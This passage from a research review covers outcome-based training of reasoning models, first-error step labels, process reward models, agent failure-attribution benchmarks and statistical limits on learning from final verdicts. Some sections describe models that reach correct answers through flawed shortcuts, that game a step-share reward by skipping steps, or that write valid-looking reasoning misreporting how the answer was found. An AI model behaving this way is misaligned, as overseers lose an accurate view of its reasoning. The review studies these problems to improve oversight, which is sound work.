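Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on final answers. An 8-billion-parameter model graded each solution three times. The original model caught up on ordinary Pass@K as $K$ grew, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and 2025 for every $K$ up to 1,024. The difference was much smaller on two easier sets, and training brought no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics questions.

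*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) then tested the graders by inserting errors into solutions, using the original instructions and three judgements per solution. Corrupting the reasoning barely changed how often any grader approved a solution. For newer models, which get most answers right, the average difference between CoT-Pass@K and Pass@K fell from 19.7 points to 4.1. The graders in the original study did reject many of the untrained model's correct answers, perhaps because of missing steps or obvious confusion, but CoT-Pass@K can't establish that the solutions they accepted are valid.

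### Does training make the reasoning sounder?

Optimists predict that the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning falls during training. In their own training run, Wen and colleagues found that the share of correct answers with approved reasoning rose from the first steps, on both easy and hard questions. After 180 steps, nearly all answers to the easy questions were correct, but many of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning.

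Ding and colleagues found no such improvement in a 7-billion-parameter model. As its accuracy rose during training, the share of its correct answers that had flawed reasoning stayed at around 30%. In the simple equation, a constant share means that flawed and sound reasoning succeed equally often. It could also mean that the model was starting to solve harder questions, where flaws are more common, while its reasoning on easier ones improved. Either way, the number of correct answers with flawed reasoning grew. If accuracy rises from 30% to 60% and the flawed share stays at 30%, these answers go from 9% to 18% of all attempts.

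The two results come from different models and different graders, so they don't settle the matter. The figures that Ren and colleagues report allow a more direct test of whether sound reasoning succeeds more often. They imply these success rates for attempts with and without a shortcut:

| Model | With a shortcut | Without |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 45% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 46% | 46% |
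| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7% | 14% |

For several strong models, shortcuts reach the correct answer about as often as proper derivations. When the two succeed equally often on the same question, outcome training doesn't favor derivations over shortcuts. These success rates are an imperfect test of that condition because they pool all questions. Models take more shortcuts on harder problems, which makes shortcuts look less successful than they are. The graders also misclassify some attempts, which mixes the two groups.

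Successive versions of GPT and Gemini took fewer shortcuts. So did Claude Opus until version 4.8, when its shortcut rate rose from 20% to 35%. Companies change many things between versions, so these trends are weak evidence about the effect of outcome training by itself.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted arithmetic errors in a 1-billion-parameter model's solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at all 13 stages of training, while the model's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. That fits the view that training mostly changes which approaches a model uses. But the gain in accuracy was small, and a model could make fewer errors without representing them differently.

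The evidence supports a modest version of the optimistic view, in which outcome training removes flaws that often lead to wrong answers but tends to leave those that don't. The evidence that it makes reasoning worse is thin, though it can certainly make an existing shortcut more common.

### Penalising flawed answers that are correct

If shortcuts survive because the answer check can't detect them, a grader can also check the reasoning. Ding and colleagues give 1 for a correct answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a correct answer with flawed reasoning, and −1 for a wrong answer. With these scores, the average in the first example is −0.39 and the shortcut averages −0.5, so training discourages it from the start. For a weaker model that fails on nearly every attempt, the same shortcut would still score above average. The researchers intended this because they found that flawed solutions help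 a model improve quickly early on. Scoring these solutions the same as wrong answers slowed early learning but gave better results later.

Another experiment rewarded the model for the share of steps before the first error. This backfired because the model learned to write down only high-confidence steps and skip the rest.

Mang and colleagues instead trained a scorer that grades each solution against criteria written for that problem. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. On AIME 2024, the share of questions with at least one verified solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the criteria and verified the solutions, which could favour the method, although a human check found no such bias. Minor slips that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions became longer and more detailed.

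### Valid steps that misreport how the model found the answer

A solution can be valid line by line and still give a false account of where the answer came from. For example, a model may recall an answer and then write a correct derivation for it, and a grader that checks steps would find no error. A solution can also be poor mathematics but honest about how the model got its answer, as when one model that Ren and colleagues examined wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed".

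Finding misreports requires a different test, such as changing the written reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning and whether the reasoning is enough to verify the answer. Outcome training didn't generally improve either measure. The exceptions were tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, perhaps because the model needed to use its reasoning to make such gains. On some matrix problems, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

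Misreporting matters a great deal to an overseer who reads the reasoning to learn what the model is doing, though it may not matter to someone who only wants a correct proof.

### Proofs and formal checkers

When the answer is itself a formal proof, checking the answer also checks nearly all of the reasoning. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every inference follows from the rules, so an attempt with an invalid step always earns zero reward. That is below the average reward whenever any other attempt succeeds, so the reward cannot reinforce an invalid shortcut.

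The checker doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem, or whether any informal explanation that comes with the proof is right. It also accepts valid steps that contribute nothing. Its strictness may make successes rare, as with the 20-step lock.

Checking only the final answer does not protect against flawed reasoning in plain-language proofs. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) finds that training on final answers makes consecutive steps fit together better without necessarily making the whole argument valid. This may make the errors in an invalid proof harder to find.

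Program tests fall between an answer check and a proof checker, because they run the whole program but only on some inputs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines a training run in which 8.8% of the rewarded programs failed a more thorough set of tests. About half of those programs were wrong, and many of the others failed because of faults in the more thorough tests.

### Good steps in failed attempts

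Outcome training also penalises good steps when a later step fails. In the first example, this does little lasting harm, because only 10% of sound attempts fail and the average credit for sound reasoning is still +0.95.

The harm lasts when a good step usually comes before a failure. Suppose a model knows the right method for a problem but makes so many algebra mistakes that the method succeeds only 30% of the time. If the model's average success rate is 43%, training discourages the method and favours the shortcut, which succeeds 50% of the time. The method might succeed 95% of the time after some practice with algebra, but the model gets less and less of that practice. Chen and colleagues' theory excludes this possibility by assuming that each approach has a fixed success rate.

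A learned scorer can partly correct the mistake. Uesato and colleagues trained one by labelling every step by whether the final answer was correct, so a good step in a failed solution counted as wrong. The scorer's judgements agreed with human step labels 85% of the time but with its own training labels only 77% of the time, probably because recognising a correct step was easier than predicting the final answer. Training the model on these judgements instead of directly on final answers, with no human step labels, reduced the share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%.

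## Can an expert point to the first error instead?

An expert who reads a failed episode can often identify the first wrong step. In a first-error label, the expert accepts every step before the error, rejects the step that contains it, and leaves later steps unlabelled. Training then no longer penalizes good early steps for the episode's failure. If the expert finds no error, they accept the whole episode.

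A first-error label for an episode of $H$ steps has $H+1$ possible values, one for each step and one for "no error". It therefore carries at most $\log_2(H+1)$ bits of information, while a verdict carries at most one bit. For $H = 100$, the limits are about 6.7 bits and 1 bit.

The label reaches this maximum only if all 101 answers are equally likely. If an agent gets each of 100 steps right independently with probability 0.99, the label carries about 5.1 bits on average and the verdict carries about 0.95. If the agent gets each step right only half the time, the first error nearly always comes within a few steps. The label then still carries about 2 bits, while the verdict carries almost none because nearly every episode fails.

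### Opening the lock

The 20-step lock, which opens only if all 20 two-way choices are right, shows how much the extra bits can be worth.

| Feedback | Tries needed to open the lock |
|---|---|
| Open or shut | About 524,000 on average |
| First wrong choice | At most 21, and 11 on average |
| Right or wrong for each choice | At most 2 |

With first-error labels, the agent starts with any code and switches the choice the expert rejects. Each failure permanently corrects one choice, so the agent fails at most 20 times. About half of its initial choices are right by luck, so it needs only 11 tries on average.

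In *Combinatorial Cascading Bandits*, Kveton, Wen and colleagues (2015) study a random version of this feedback. Their learner picks a set of items, earns a reward only if every item works, and sees the first one that fails, as when a network reports the first broken link on a route. They give an optimistic algorithm and prove upper bounds on its regret.

Most of the advantage disappears if the agent has only a fixed log of random episodes. The expert labels step 20 only if the first 19 choices were right, which happens in one random episode out of 524,288. A verdict reveals the code only if all 20 were right, which happens in one out of 1,048,576. First-error labels therefore only halve the data needed to learn the full code, and that amount still grows exponentially with the code's length, as Ren and Xie prove it does for verdicts. A log of 1,000 random episodes would usually reveal only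 the first ten or so choices.

A better agent gets labels on later steps. If the agent is right on 99% of steps, the expert reaches step 100 in 37% of episodes, compared with about 0.003% if it's right on 90%. This is a reason to collect labels in rounds and retrain the agent between them. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), which studies how to learn from first-error labels and use them to improve a model that generates solutions, proves that interaction is necessary in general. Its proof compares the amount of data needed with interaction to the amount needed by a learner that only imitates recorded solutions.

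It takes much less data to train a checker that places the labels itself. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) considers a finite set $\mathcal{V}$ of candidate checkers, one of which never makes a mistake. To get an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, about

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\log|\mathcal{V}| + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

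labelled solutions are enough. For a million candidates and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, that is about 340 solutions. For infinite sets of checkers of limited complexity, the number grows only with the logarithm of the solution's length. The guarantee covers new solutions from the same source as the old ones, so it may fail once an agent trained against the checker starts to write differently.

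### Finding the error by halving the episode

A prefix is the first $h$ steps of an episode, and it is valid if it contains no error. Every prefix that ends before the first error is valid and every longer one is invalid, so an expert can find the first error by binary search. In a failed 100-step episode, the expert checks the first 50 steps, then the first 75 if those were valid or the first 25 if they weren't, and so on. Seven checks are enough, because $2^7 = 128$ is more than 100.

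This saves time only if the expert can judge a prefix without reading it. In a coding task, the expert might run the tests on the program as it stood after step 50. In a mathematical solution, judging the first 50 lines means reading all 50, so the expert might as well start at the top and stop at the first mistake.

Judging a prefix by the state it leads to creates a further problem. A later step may have repaired an earlier error, so the error the search finds depends on where the checks fall. Suppose an agent makes an error at step 20, which it later repairs, and another at step 40, which it never repairs. The check after step 50 finds a problem, so the expert next checks the state after step 25. If the agent repaired the first error at step 24, that state looks fine and the search ends at step 40. If it made the repair at step 30, the error is still visible at step 25 and the search ends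 at step 20.

Unreliable checks also add up. If each check is right 90% of the time, all seven are right only 48% of the time.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, use a language model instead of an expert to find the first error. Their algorithm, OmegaPRM, cuts a wrong solution in half and has the model write $k$ continuations from the cut. If any continuation reaches the right answer, the algorithm treats the first half as valid and searches the second half in the same way. Otherwise, it searches the first half. For a 100-step solution and $k = 8$, the search needs about 56 continuations, whereas testing every step would need 800.

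OmegaPRM keeps all the continuations in a tree and searches some of them for errors too. It prioritizes wrong answers that start from a point where the model usually succeeds, since these contain mistakes the model could have avoided. Luo and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million step labels this way, trained a process reward model on them, and used its scores to weight a vote among many answers. Gemini Pro's success rate on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4%, though some of that gain comes from voting rather than the labels.

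The search assumes that restarts never give a false result. But as with Math-Shepherd's hard labels, the model may recover from a wrong step and still reach the right answer. The search then moves past the real error and can't return to it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reduces this problem by having a language model read the successful continuation and label the step as incorrect if the continuation had to fix a flaw in it.

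### PRM800K and the rule of stopping early

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected first-error labels from people. Their data set, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 wrote for 12,000 mathematics problems. Labellers marked a step as positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. In the main phase, which supplied about 95% of the labels, labellers stopped at the first negative step.

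The researchers give two reasons for stopping at the first mistake. It makes the comparison with outcome supervision cleaner, because both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, and for a wrong one they differ only in whether they locate the first mistake. It also keeps the labelling effort similar, because when the final answer is hard to check, a person has to look for a mistake anyway to decide whether the solution is correct.

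Most of the solutions selected for labelling had wrong answers but high ratings from the current process reward model, because such a solution must contain at least one step that the model misjudged. In smaller experiments, random selection needed about 2.6 times as many labels to achieve the same performance.

The final process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On 234 recent questions from science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models and identical solutions. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data, but in that experiment the labels came from the large reward model instead of people. None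 of the experiments used the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions.

Other researchers label the steps after the first error, but they disagree about how. Suppose step 2 of a solution finds $x = 2$ when the right value is 3, step 3 does correct algebra with the wrong value, and step 4 corrects the mistake. *AutoPRM* (2024) marks everything after the first significant error as incorrect, so it would reject both steps 3 and 4. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) rejects steps that build on an error, such as step 3, but accepts steps that correct it, such as step 4, or that start again with sound reasoning.

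| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error (Lightman and colleagues) | Right | Wrong | No label | No label |
| Reject everything afterwards (*AutoPRM*) | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Judge each later step (*Beyond the First Error*) | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Rejecting every step after the first error teaches a model that noticing its own mistake is wrong. Ending the feedback at the first error avoids that, but the model then learns nothing about repairing errors. This matters more now that models routinely review their own work.

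### How well can models find the first error?

The standard test for mathematics is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which contains 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them, so a model scores well only if it both locates first errors and accepts error-free solutions.

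| Model | ProcessBench score in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Trained on Math-Shepherd's labels from restarts | 31.5 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model | 71.5 |
| o1-mini, a reasoning model | 87.9 |

o1-mini's score from 2024 still compares well with that of the best 2026 judge described earlier, which scored 85.2. Gan and colleagues found that, among reward models that score every step in one pass, one with a lot of additional step supervision was still the best overall.

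Lucky guesses about position don't explain these results. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests two small language models on ProcessBench solutions that contain an error. The 7-billion-parameter model found the exact step in 52% of the grade-school solutions and 33% of those from Omni-MATH, the hardest set. The best strategy based on position alone would have found it in 19% and 23%.

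Some of the remaining errors reflect different conventions about what counts as an error. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a checker to flag the first step that lacks a justification, even if the step is true. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only when it affects whether the solution is valid. During training, the number of solutions the checker flagged too early by ProcessBench's standard rose from 158 to 379. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference in convention explains most of the checker's lower score but hasn't tested this.

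Newer tests cover more than the first error. *GPRM* (2026) describes PRMBench as requiring a model to find every wrong step. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses leading models' solutions to recent olympiad problems, many of which have no single answer to check. It counts a step as wrong if the step follows from an earlier mistake, even when its own logic is sound.

### Finding the decisive error in an agent's log

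The first mistake in an agent's log is often harmless, so researchers usually look for the mistake that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls an error decisive if correcting it, and acting correctly from then on, would have turned failure into success. Its data set, Who&When, labels the earliest decisive error in each of 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents.

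This definition is too broad if taken literally. Correcting even a harmless early slip leads to success if every later step goes right, so annotators have to use their judgement to skip such slips. LongRCA Bench states the rule more tightly, as the earliest decisive error that remains unrepaired when the run ends.

In 2025, the best method on Who&When found the exact step in only 14.2% of runs. Results are much better now, but they depend heavily on the length of the run and the origin of the error. The table gives the highest accuracy from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026), *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin et al., 2026) and the LongRCA Bench work (Zhang et al.).

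| Test | Average steps | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro (300 text runs) | About 8 across the full benchmark | 80.3% |
| Who&When | 22 | 52.7% |
| TrajErrBench, coding tasks | 120 | 24.4% |
| LongRCA Bench | 156 | 24.1% |

The 80.3% comes from planted errors. *ReCast* (2026) explains that each Who&When Pro example is a successful run with one error inserted, kept only if the run then fails. The correct label is therefore known for certain, but the error may be easier to find than one that arose naturally.

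The other tests differ in their tasks as well as their length. But accuracy drops steeply even with the same model and methods. Five existing methods found the step in 30% to 36% of the Who&When runs and only 3% to 13% of the LongRCA runs. One of them, the method from *FALAT* (2026), found it in 2.8% of the runs on LongRCA Bench. *FALAT* had reported 46.0% and 29.1% on the two parts of Who&When with its best configuration.

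Leading models also do fairly well without a specialised method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted several models directly. On short Who&When runs, GPT-5.6 Terra did best, at 52.4%. On longer runs, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, at 39.3%, ahead of the newer Opus 5 at 35.7%. The percentages imply only 28 longer runs, so the two Claude models differ by a single run.

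Some low scores may come from miscounting. When Deng and colleagues gave the model GLM-5.2 a whole log at once, it named the exact step in 17.9% of runs but came within one step in 46.7%. Their method, which traces how later steps used the results of earlier ones, scored 52.7% on exact steps and 57.1% within one step. Its lead shrinks from about 35 points to about 10 when near misses count. *DoVer* (2025) also found that numbering the steps in the log improved accuracy substantially, though GPT-5 reached only about 20%.

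Zheng, Wu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that models contain information about the error that is missing from their answers. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a classifier found the step containing the error in 47.6% of short runs, while the best prompt found it in 14.3%. But the classifiers learned from labelled runs, so some of their advantage may come from patterns in the data set, such as where errors tend to occur.

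Even imperfect diagnoses can help an agent. Qi and colleagues turned each diagnosis into advice and ran the same task again, which raised the success rate by 10.8% on average. Deng and colleagues used diagnoses to revise an agent's written instructions, which improved results on new tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points compared with the same procedure without diagnoses. In both cases the agent received an explanation of the error as well as its location, so the gains don't measure the value of the location alone.

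### When experts choose different steps

People agree much more readily that a solution is correct than on where a wrong one fails. ProcessBench started with three annotators per solution, all with doctoral-level mathematical expertise, and added up to two more until three agreed. For the hardest problems, the first three agreed on 80.1% of the correct solutions and 47.8% of the wrong ones. These figures exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that the researchers discarded, mostly because no three of the five agreed.

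Agreement on agent logs varies widely. On Who&When, the three experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. Qi and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa (another measure that corrects for chance) of 0.91 for customer-service tasks and 0.67 for much longer coding tasks. *CodeTracer* (2026), whose annotators worked backwards from the failing test, reports a kappa of 0.73. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, of 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent responsible.

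LongRCA Bench has the lowest agreement, at 40.3%. Accepting answers up to five steps apart raises this only to 50.3%, so most disagreements are about which error mattered, not its exact position. If each run has one true answer and annotators work independently, a typical annotator can be right at most about 63% of the time, since $0.63^2$ is about 0.40. If mistakes are spread evenly over 156 steps, a label with that accuracy carries about 3.7 bits, which is about half the 7.3 bits of a perfectly accurate label but still more than a verdict provides.

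A run may not have a single correct answer for the first error, though. *DoVer* relabelled some Who&When runs and found several in which more than one step was defensible, often because the agent had tried different strategies in turn. *SearchAuditor* (2026) therefore has annotators mark a range of acceptable steps around the critical one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further by keeping several perspectives on each failure and treating the disagreement as information.

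### Errors that the agent repairs

Agents make many mistakes that don't affect the outcome. Qi and colleagues had three annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs and found 381, or 7.6 per run. Of the 331 that weren't critical errors, the agent later repaired 62%. Another 31% persisted to the end of the run, and the rest had no effect.

Unlike a first-error label in mathematics, a decisive-error label therefore doesn't imply that the earlier steps are correct. They may include mistakes that the agent later repaired, so training an agent to imitate all of those steps would also train it to repeat the mistakes.

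An agent may also repair an error but then run out of time because the repair took 60 of its 100 steps. Qi and colleagues keep a repaired error as a candidate for the critical error if the repair took more than half of the run. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but ignoring the length of repairs would mean blaming whatever the agent was doing when time ran out.

### Choices that look wrong only afterwards

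Suppose an agent books a table at a restaurant with excellent reviews and learns 40 steps later that the kitchen can't handle the user's allergy. The booking led to the failure, but it was a reasonable choice if the agent had seen no mention of allergies. An expert who reads the log from the end can easily blame the booking, because they know what happened next.

*CoLFA* (2026) tells its model judge to assess each action by the information available at that step, and to use the outcome only as a reference. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) applies a similar rule to searches that find nothing, counting the first attempt as legitimate exploration and a repeat of the same search as an error. *Failure as a Process* has annotators separately mark the decisive error, the point at which the run could no longer recover in practice, and the first visible sign of trouble.

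These rules matter for training because if the expert marks a reasonable choice as the error just because it turned out badly, the agent learns to avoid actions that are good on average. An expected return averages out bad luck over many episodes, but an expert who explains one failure at a time doesn't have that average.

### Errors of omission

When an agent fails because it left something out, it is unclear which step to label as the first error. An agent that never checks the delivery address, for example, could have checked it at any step before the payment. An expert might label the step where the address first appeared on screen, the payment, or the final message that reports success.

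The payment is probably the most useful step to mark as the first error, because it is the last point at which checking the address could have prevented the failure. The agent then learns not to pay in that situation, provided its state records that it hasn't checked the address. Even with a good convention for choosing the first error, the label doesn't show what the agent should have done, so the expert has to add that in words or by demonstration.

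### How long a label takes

Finding the decisive error takes experts a long time. The three experts who annotated Who&When spent 84.3 hours on 184 runs, or about 27 minutes per run. The runs averaged only 22 steps, but the experts sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used to check whether it had missed something. At the same pace per step, a run of 156 steps would take more than three hours.

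Help from a model may shorten the work. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers could see a model's suggested location as they looked for fabricated or unsupported content, and they spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run. The tasks differ, so the two figures don't show how much time the suggestion saved. The suggestion may also have influenced the reviewers' answers.

Disagreement adds to the cost. Under ProcessBench's rules, each label that survived took about five expert readings, counting those spent on discarded solutions.

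Lightman and colleagues argue that labeling the first error takes an expert about as much work as giving a verdict. This is true of proofs, where the expert has to read the steps either way, but not of many agent tasks. An expert can often see from the final screen that the agent ordered the wrong lunch, but has to read the whole log to find out why.

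## How should an expert supervise a long agent episode?

Reading the whole log gets harder as agents take on longer jobs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks job length with the 50% time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in skilled human time, that an agent should complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Success and failure are equally likely on a task at the 50% horizon, so a verdict carries a full bit of information, but at 27 hours that single bit has to cover more than three working days of skilled human work.

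The number of hours is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human task times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Equal multiples of human time also aren't equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

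### How evidence about early steps fades

An agent that opens the wrong data file at step 10 of 200 may notice later and switch files, and an agent that opens the right file may still fail for some other reason. Both possibilities weaken the link between step 10 and the verdict.

*The Critical Horizon* puts a limit on how much of that link can survive. Compare the situations an agent may be in just after a good step $t$, with probabilities $P$, and just after a bad one, with probabilities $Q$. The signal $\Delta^2$ measures how different they are:

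$$\Delta^2 = \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\left(\frac{P}{Q} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

The contraction rate $\eta$ is the largest share of this difference that can survive one further step. If $\eta = 1$, nothing need be lost, and if $\eta = 0$, a single step erases everything. After the remaining $H-t$ steps, at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ is left in the verdict. Telling a good step from a bad one then takes at least about $1/(\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2)$ verdicts, so with $n$ verdicts an overseer can judge steps only up to a certain distance from the end:

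$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}.$$

The paper's example is a semiconductor line with 50 stages, a signal of 0.2 and 10,000 tested wafers. With $\eta = 0.85$, the critical horizon is about 47 steps, so the final test can't show whether the first stages went well. With $\eta = 0.90$, it is about 72 steps, so the final test may be enough. The table extends the example to other numbers of verdicts.

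| Contraction rate | 500 verdicts | 10,000 verdicts | 1 million verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 28 steps | 47 steps | 75 steps |
| 0.90 | 44 steps | 72 steps | 116 steps |
| 0.99 | 458 steps | 756 steps | 1,214 steps |

The contraction rate matters far more than the number of verdicts. At a rate of 0.85, a hundred times as many verdicts add only 28 steps to the horizon. These rows may not describe real agents, because the paper tested the decay only on simulated chains with a known contraction rate. In one simulation with $\eta = 0.7$ and 1,000 samples, the formula gave a horizon of 26 steps, and the accuracy of a simple test fell to chance at about 23 steps.

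### Do the early steps still matter?

A step's effect on success fades along with the evidence about it. In the example with $\eta = 0.85$, a good or bad step 47 steps before the end changes the success rate by at most about half a percentage point. If the same bounds hold for every step, all earlier steps together can change it by only about 6 points, however long the episode is. An agent therefore loses little by never learning which of those steps were bad, at least while the rest of its behaviour stays the same.

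That last condition is important because evidence can fade for two different reasons. If the agent reliably repairs its early mistakes, they don't matter much. But an early mistake may also leave no trace because the agent nearly always fails later anyway. Under an all-success rule with no repairs, the contraction rate is the chance $p$ that a step is right. An agent with $p = 0.9$ currently gains almost nothing from fixing its first step, but it can never complete the task without fixing it. As its later steps improve, the evidence about the early ones returns. Raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 extends the horizon for 10,000 verdicts from 72 steps to 756.

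The bound also applies only to learning from verdicts, without using the rest of the log. Suppose a run is always either on track or off track, stays in the same condition with probability 0.96 at each step, and succeeds exactly when it ends on track. This gives $\eta \approx 0.85$. A hundred steps before the end, being on track raises the chance of success by only 0.02 percentage points compared with being off track, and detecting that difference from verdicts alone would take around 17 million episodes. A learner that can see the condition in the log needs far fewer. It can learn from a few verdicts that ending on track is good, and from the logged transitions that a run on track tends to stay there. It can then work backwards to conclude that being on track is better at every step.

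This is why the bound doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues' guarantee for logged data with good state-action coverage. *The Critical Horizon* argues that the guarantee doesn't apply in its setting because the coverage coefficient grows exponentially with the horizon. But fading evidence doesn't imply poor coverage. In the example, both conditions occur constantly, and strong mixing generally makes every broad condition common. Coverage becomes poor when the learner has no such summary and must treat each complete history as a new state. Real logs don't record whether the agent is on track, so the pessimistic reading may still be right for many agents.

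Practical experience also suggests that agents can learn without anyone judging each early step. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes coding runs of tens to hundreds of steps in which the usual reward is a single test result at the end. It still reports substantial gains for the earlier systems DeepSWE and SWE-Master from training in environments that run the code. Pretraining helps by giving such agents a reasonable starting policy.

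*The Critical Horizon* uses the limit to explain why value networks make nearly constant predictions early in a long answer, and calls this behaviour statistically optimal. The limit may not fully explain it, because VinePPO's restarts gave better estimates from the same final-answer check, although they also produced many more answers to learn from.

### Measuring the contraction rate in an agent

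One way to estimate $\eta$ is to grade the agent's situation at successive points and count how often each grade leads to each other grade. *The Critical Horizon* gives an invented example for a reasoning model.

| Grade now | Next: on track | Next: minor error | Next: fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Minor error | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Fatal error | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

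The more two rows overlap, the less can be inferred about the present grade from the next one. The least similar rows, "on track" and "fatal error", overlap by 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4, so $\eta$ is at most 0.6. The paper uses a cruder bound, based on the table's smallest entry, and gets 0.7. With a million verdicts and a signal of 0.1, using 0.6 instead of 0.7 lowers the critical horizon from 32 steps to about 23. Both figures are upper limits on the true horizon.

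A single click rarely changes an agent's grade, so it makes more sense to space the grades 25 steps apart. Suppose 90% of runs in good shape are still in good shape 25 steps later, and 40% of runs in bad shape have recovered. The two rows of the transition matrix then overlap by half, which gives a contraction rate of at most 0.5 per 25 steps, or about 0.973 per step. With 10,000 verdicts and a signal of 0.2, the horizon would be at most about 274 steps.

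The grades also have to capture everything that matters later, and a simple check can show when they don't. In this example, the gap between the two groups is 50 points after 25 steps, so it should be 25 points after 50 steps. If it is still 40, the runs differ in some lasting way that the grades don't capture, such as a wrong assumption nobody has noticed.

Where the environment allows restarts, a developer can measure the decay more directly by planting the same kind of error at different points and letting each run finish. If an error 10 steps from the end lowers the success rate by 30 points, and one 30 steps from the end lowers it by 15, the effect halves every 20 steps. The formula squares the differences, so the squared effect falls to a quarter over those 20 steps, which gives $\eta = 0.25^{1/20}$, or about 0.93. This estimate applies only to the current agent, so the developer needs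 to repeat the measurement as the agent improves.

### Why more runs of the same task help little

Running the agent many times on each task is an obvious way to get more verdicts. But if the outcomes of different runs have a correlation of $\rho$, then $W$ runs reduce the noise only as much as

$$W_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W}{1 + (W-1)\rho}$$

independent runs would, and this number never exceeds $1/\rho$. With $\rho = 0.2$, 500 runs are worth about 5. At $\eta = 0.85$, even 5 fully independent runs per task would extend the critical horizon by only 10 steps. On grade-school mathematics problems, *The Critical Horizon* measured a correlation of about 0.49 between a language model's answers, and 16 answers were worth only 2.2.

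This cap doesn't apply to independent restarts from one saved state, which are uncorrelated once that state is fixed, as the paper assumes in another theorem. The 0.49 probably arises because some problems are easier than others, so answers to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Sixteen restarts therefore provide sixteen independent pieces of evidence about the state they start from. They provide much less evidence about how the agent handles other tasks, which is better measured by running more tasks once each.

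### Where to put checkpoints

A checkpoint is a review of the work partway through an episode. It shortens the delay between a step and its review, so a checkpoint at step 50 can reveal a mistake at step 40 before later steps hide it. The longest stretch without a review matters most. With $m$ checkpoints in an episode of $H$ steps, even spacing minimizes that stretch to $H/(m+1)$ steps, rounded up.

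In a 20-step simulation with $\eta = 0.9$ and three checkpoints, reviewing at steps 5, 10 and 15 gave a worst-case error of 0.41. Bunching the reviews early or late, or placing them at random, gave errors of 0.69 to 0.77. A 300-step computer task with $\eta = 0.85$ and a signal of 0.2 would need at least six checkpoints with 10,000 episodes, or ten with 500.

Checkpoints can save money even when each one costs more than a final test. In the semiconductor example, a final test costs \$10 and an intermediate inspection costs \$50. Judging the first stage from final tests alone takes at least 13,700 wafers, which cost \$137,000 to test. Adding an inspection halfway reduces the minimum to 236 wafers and about \$14,000.

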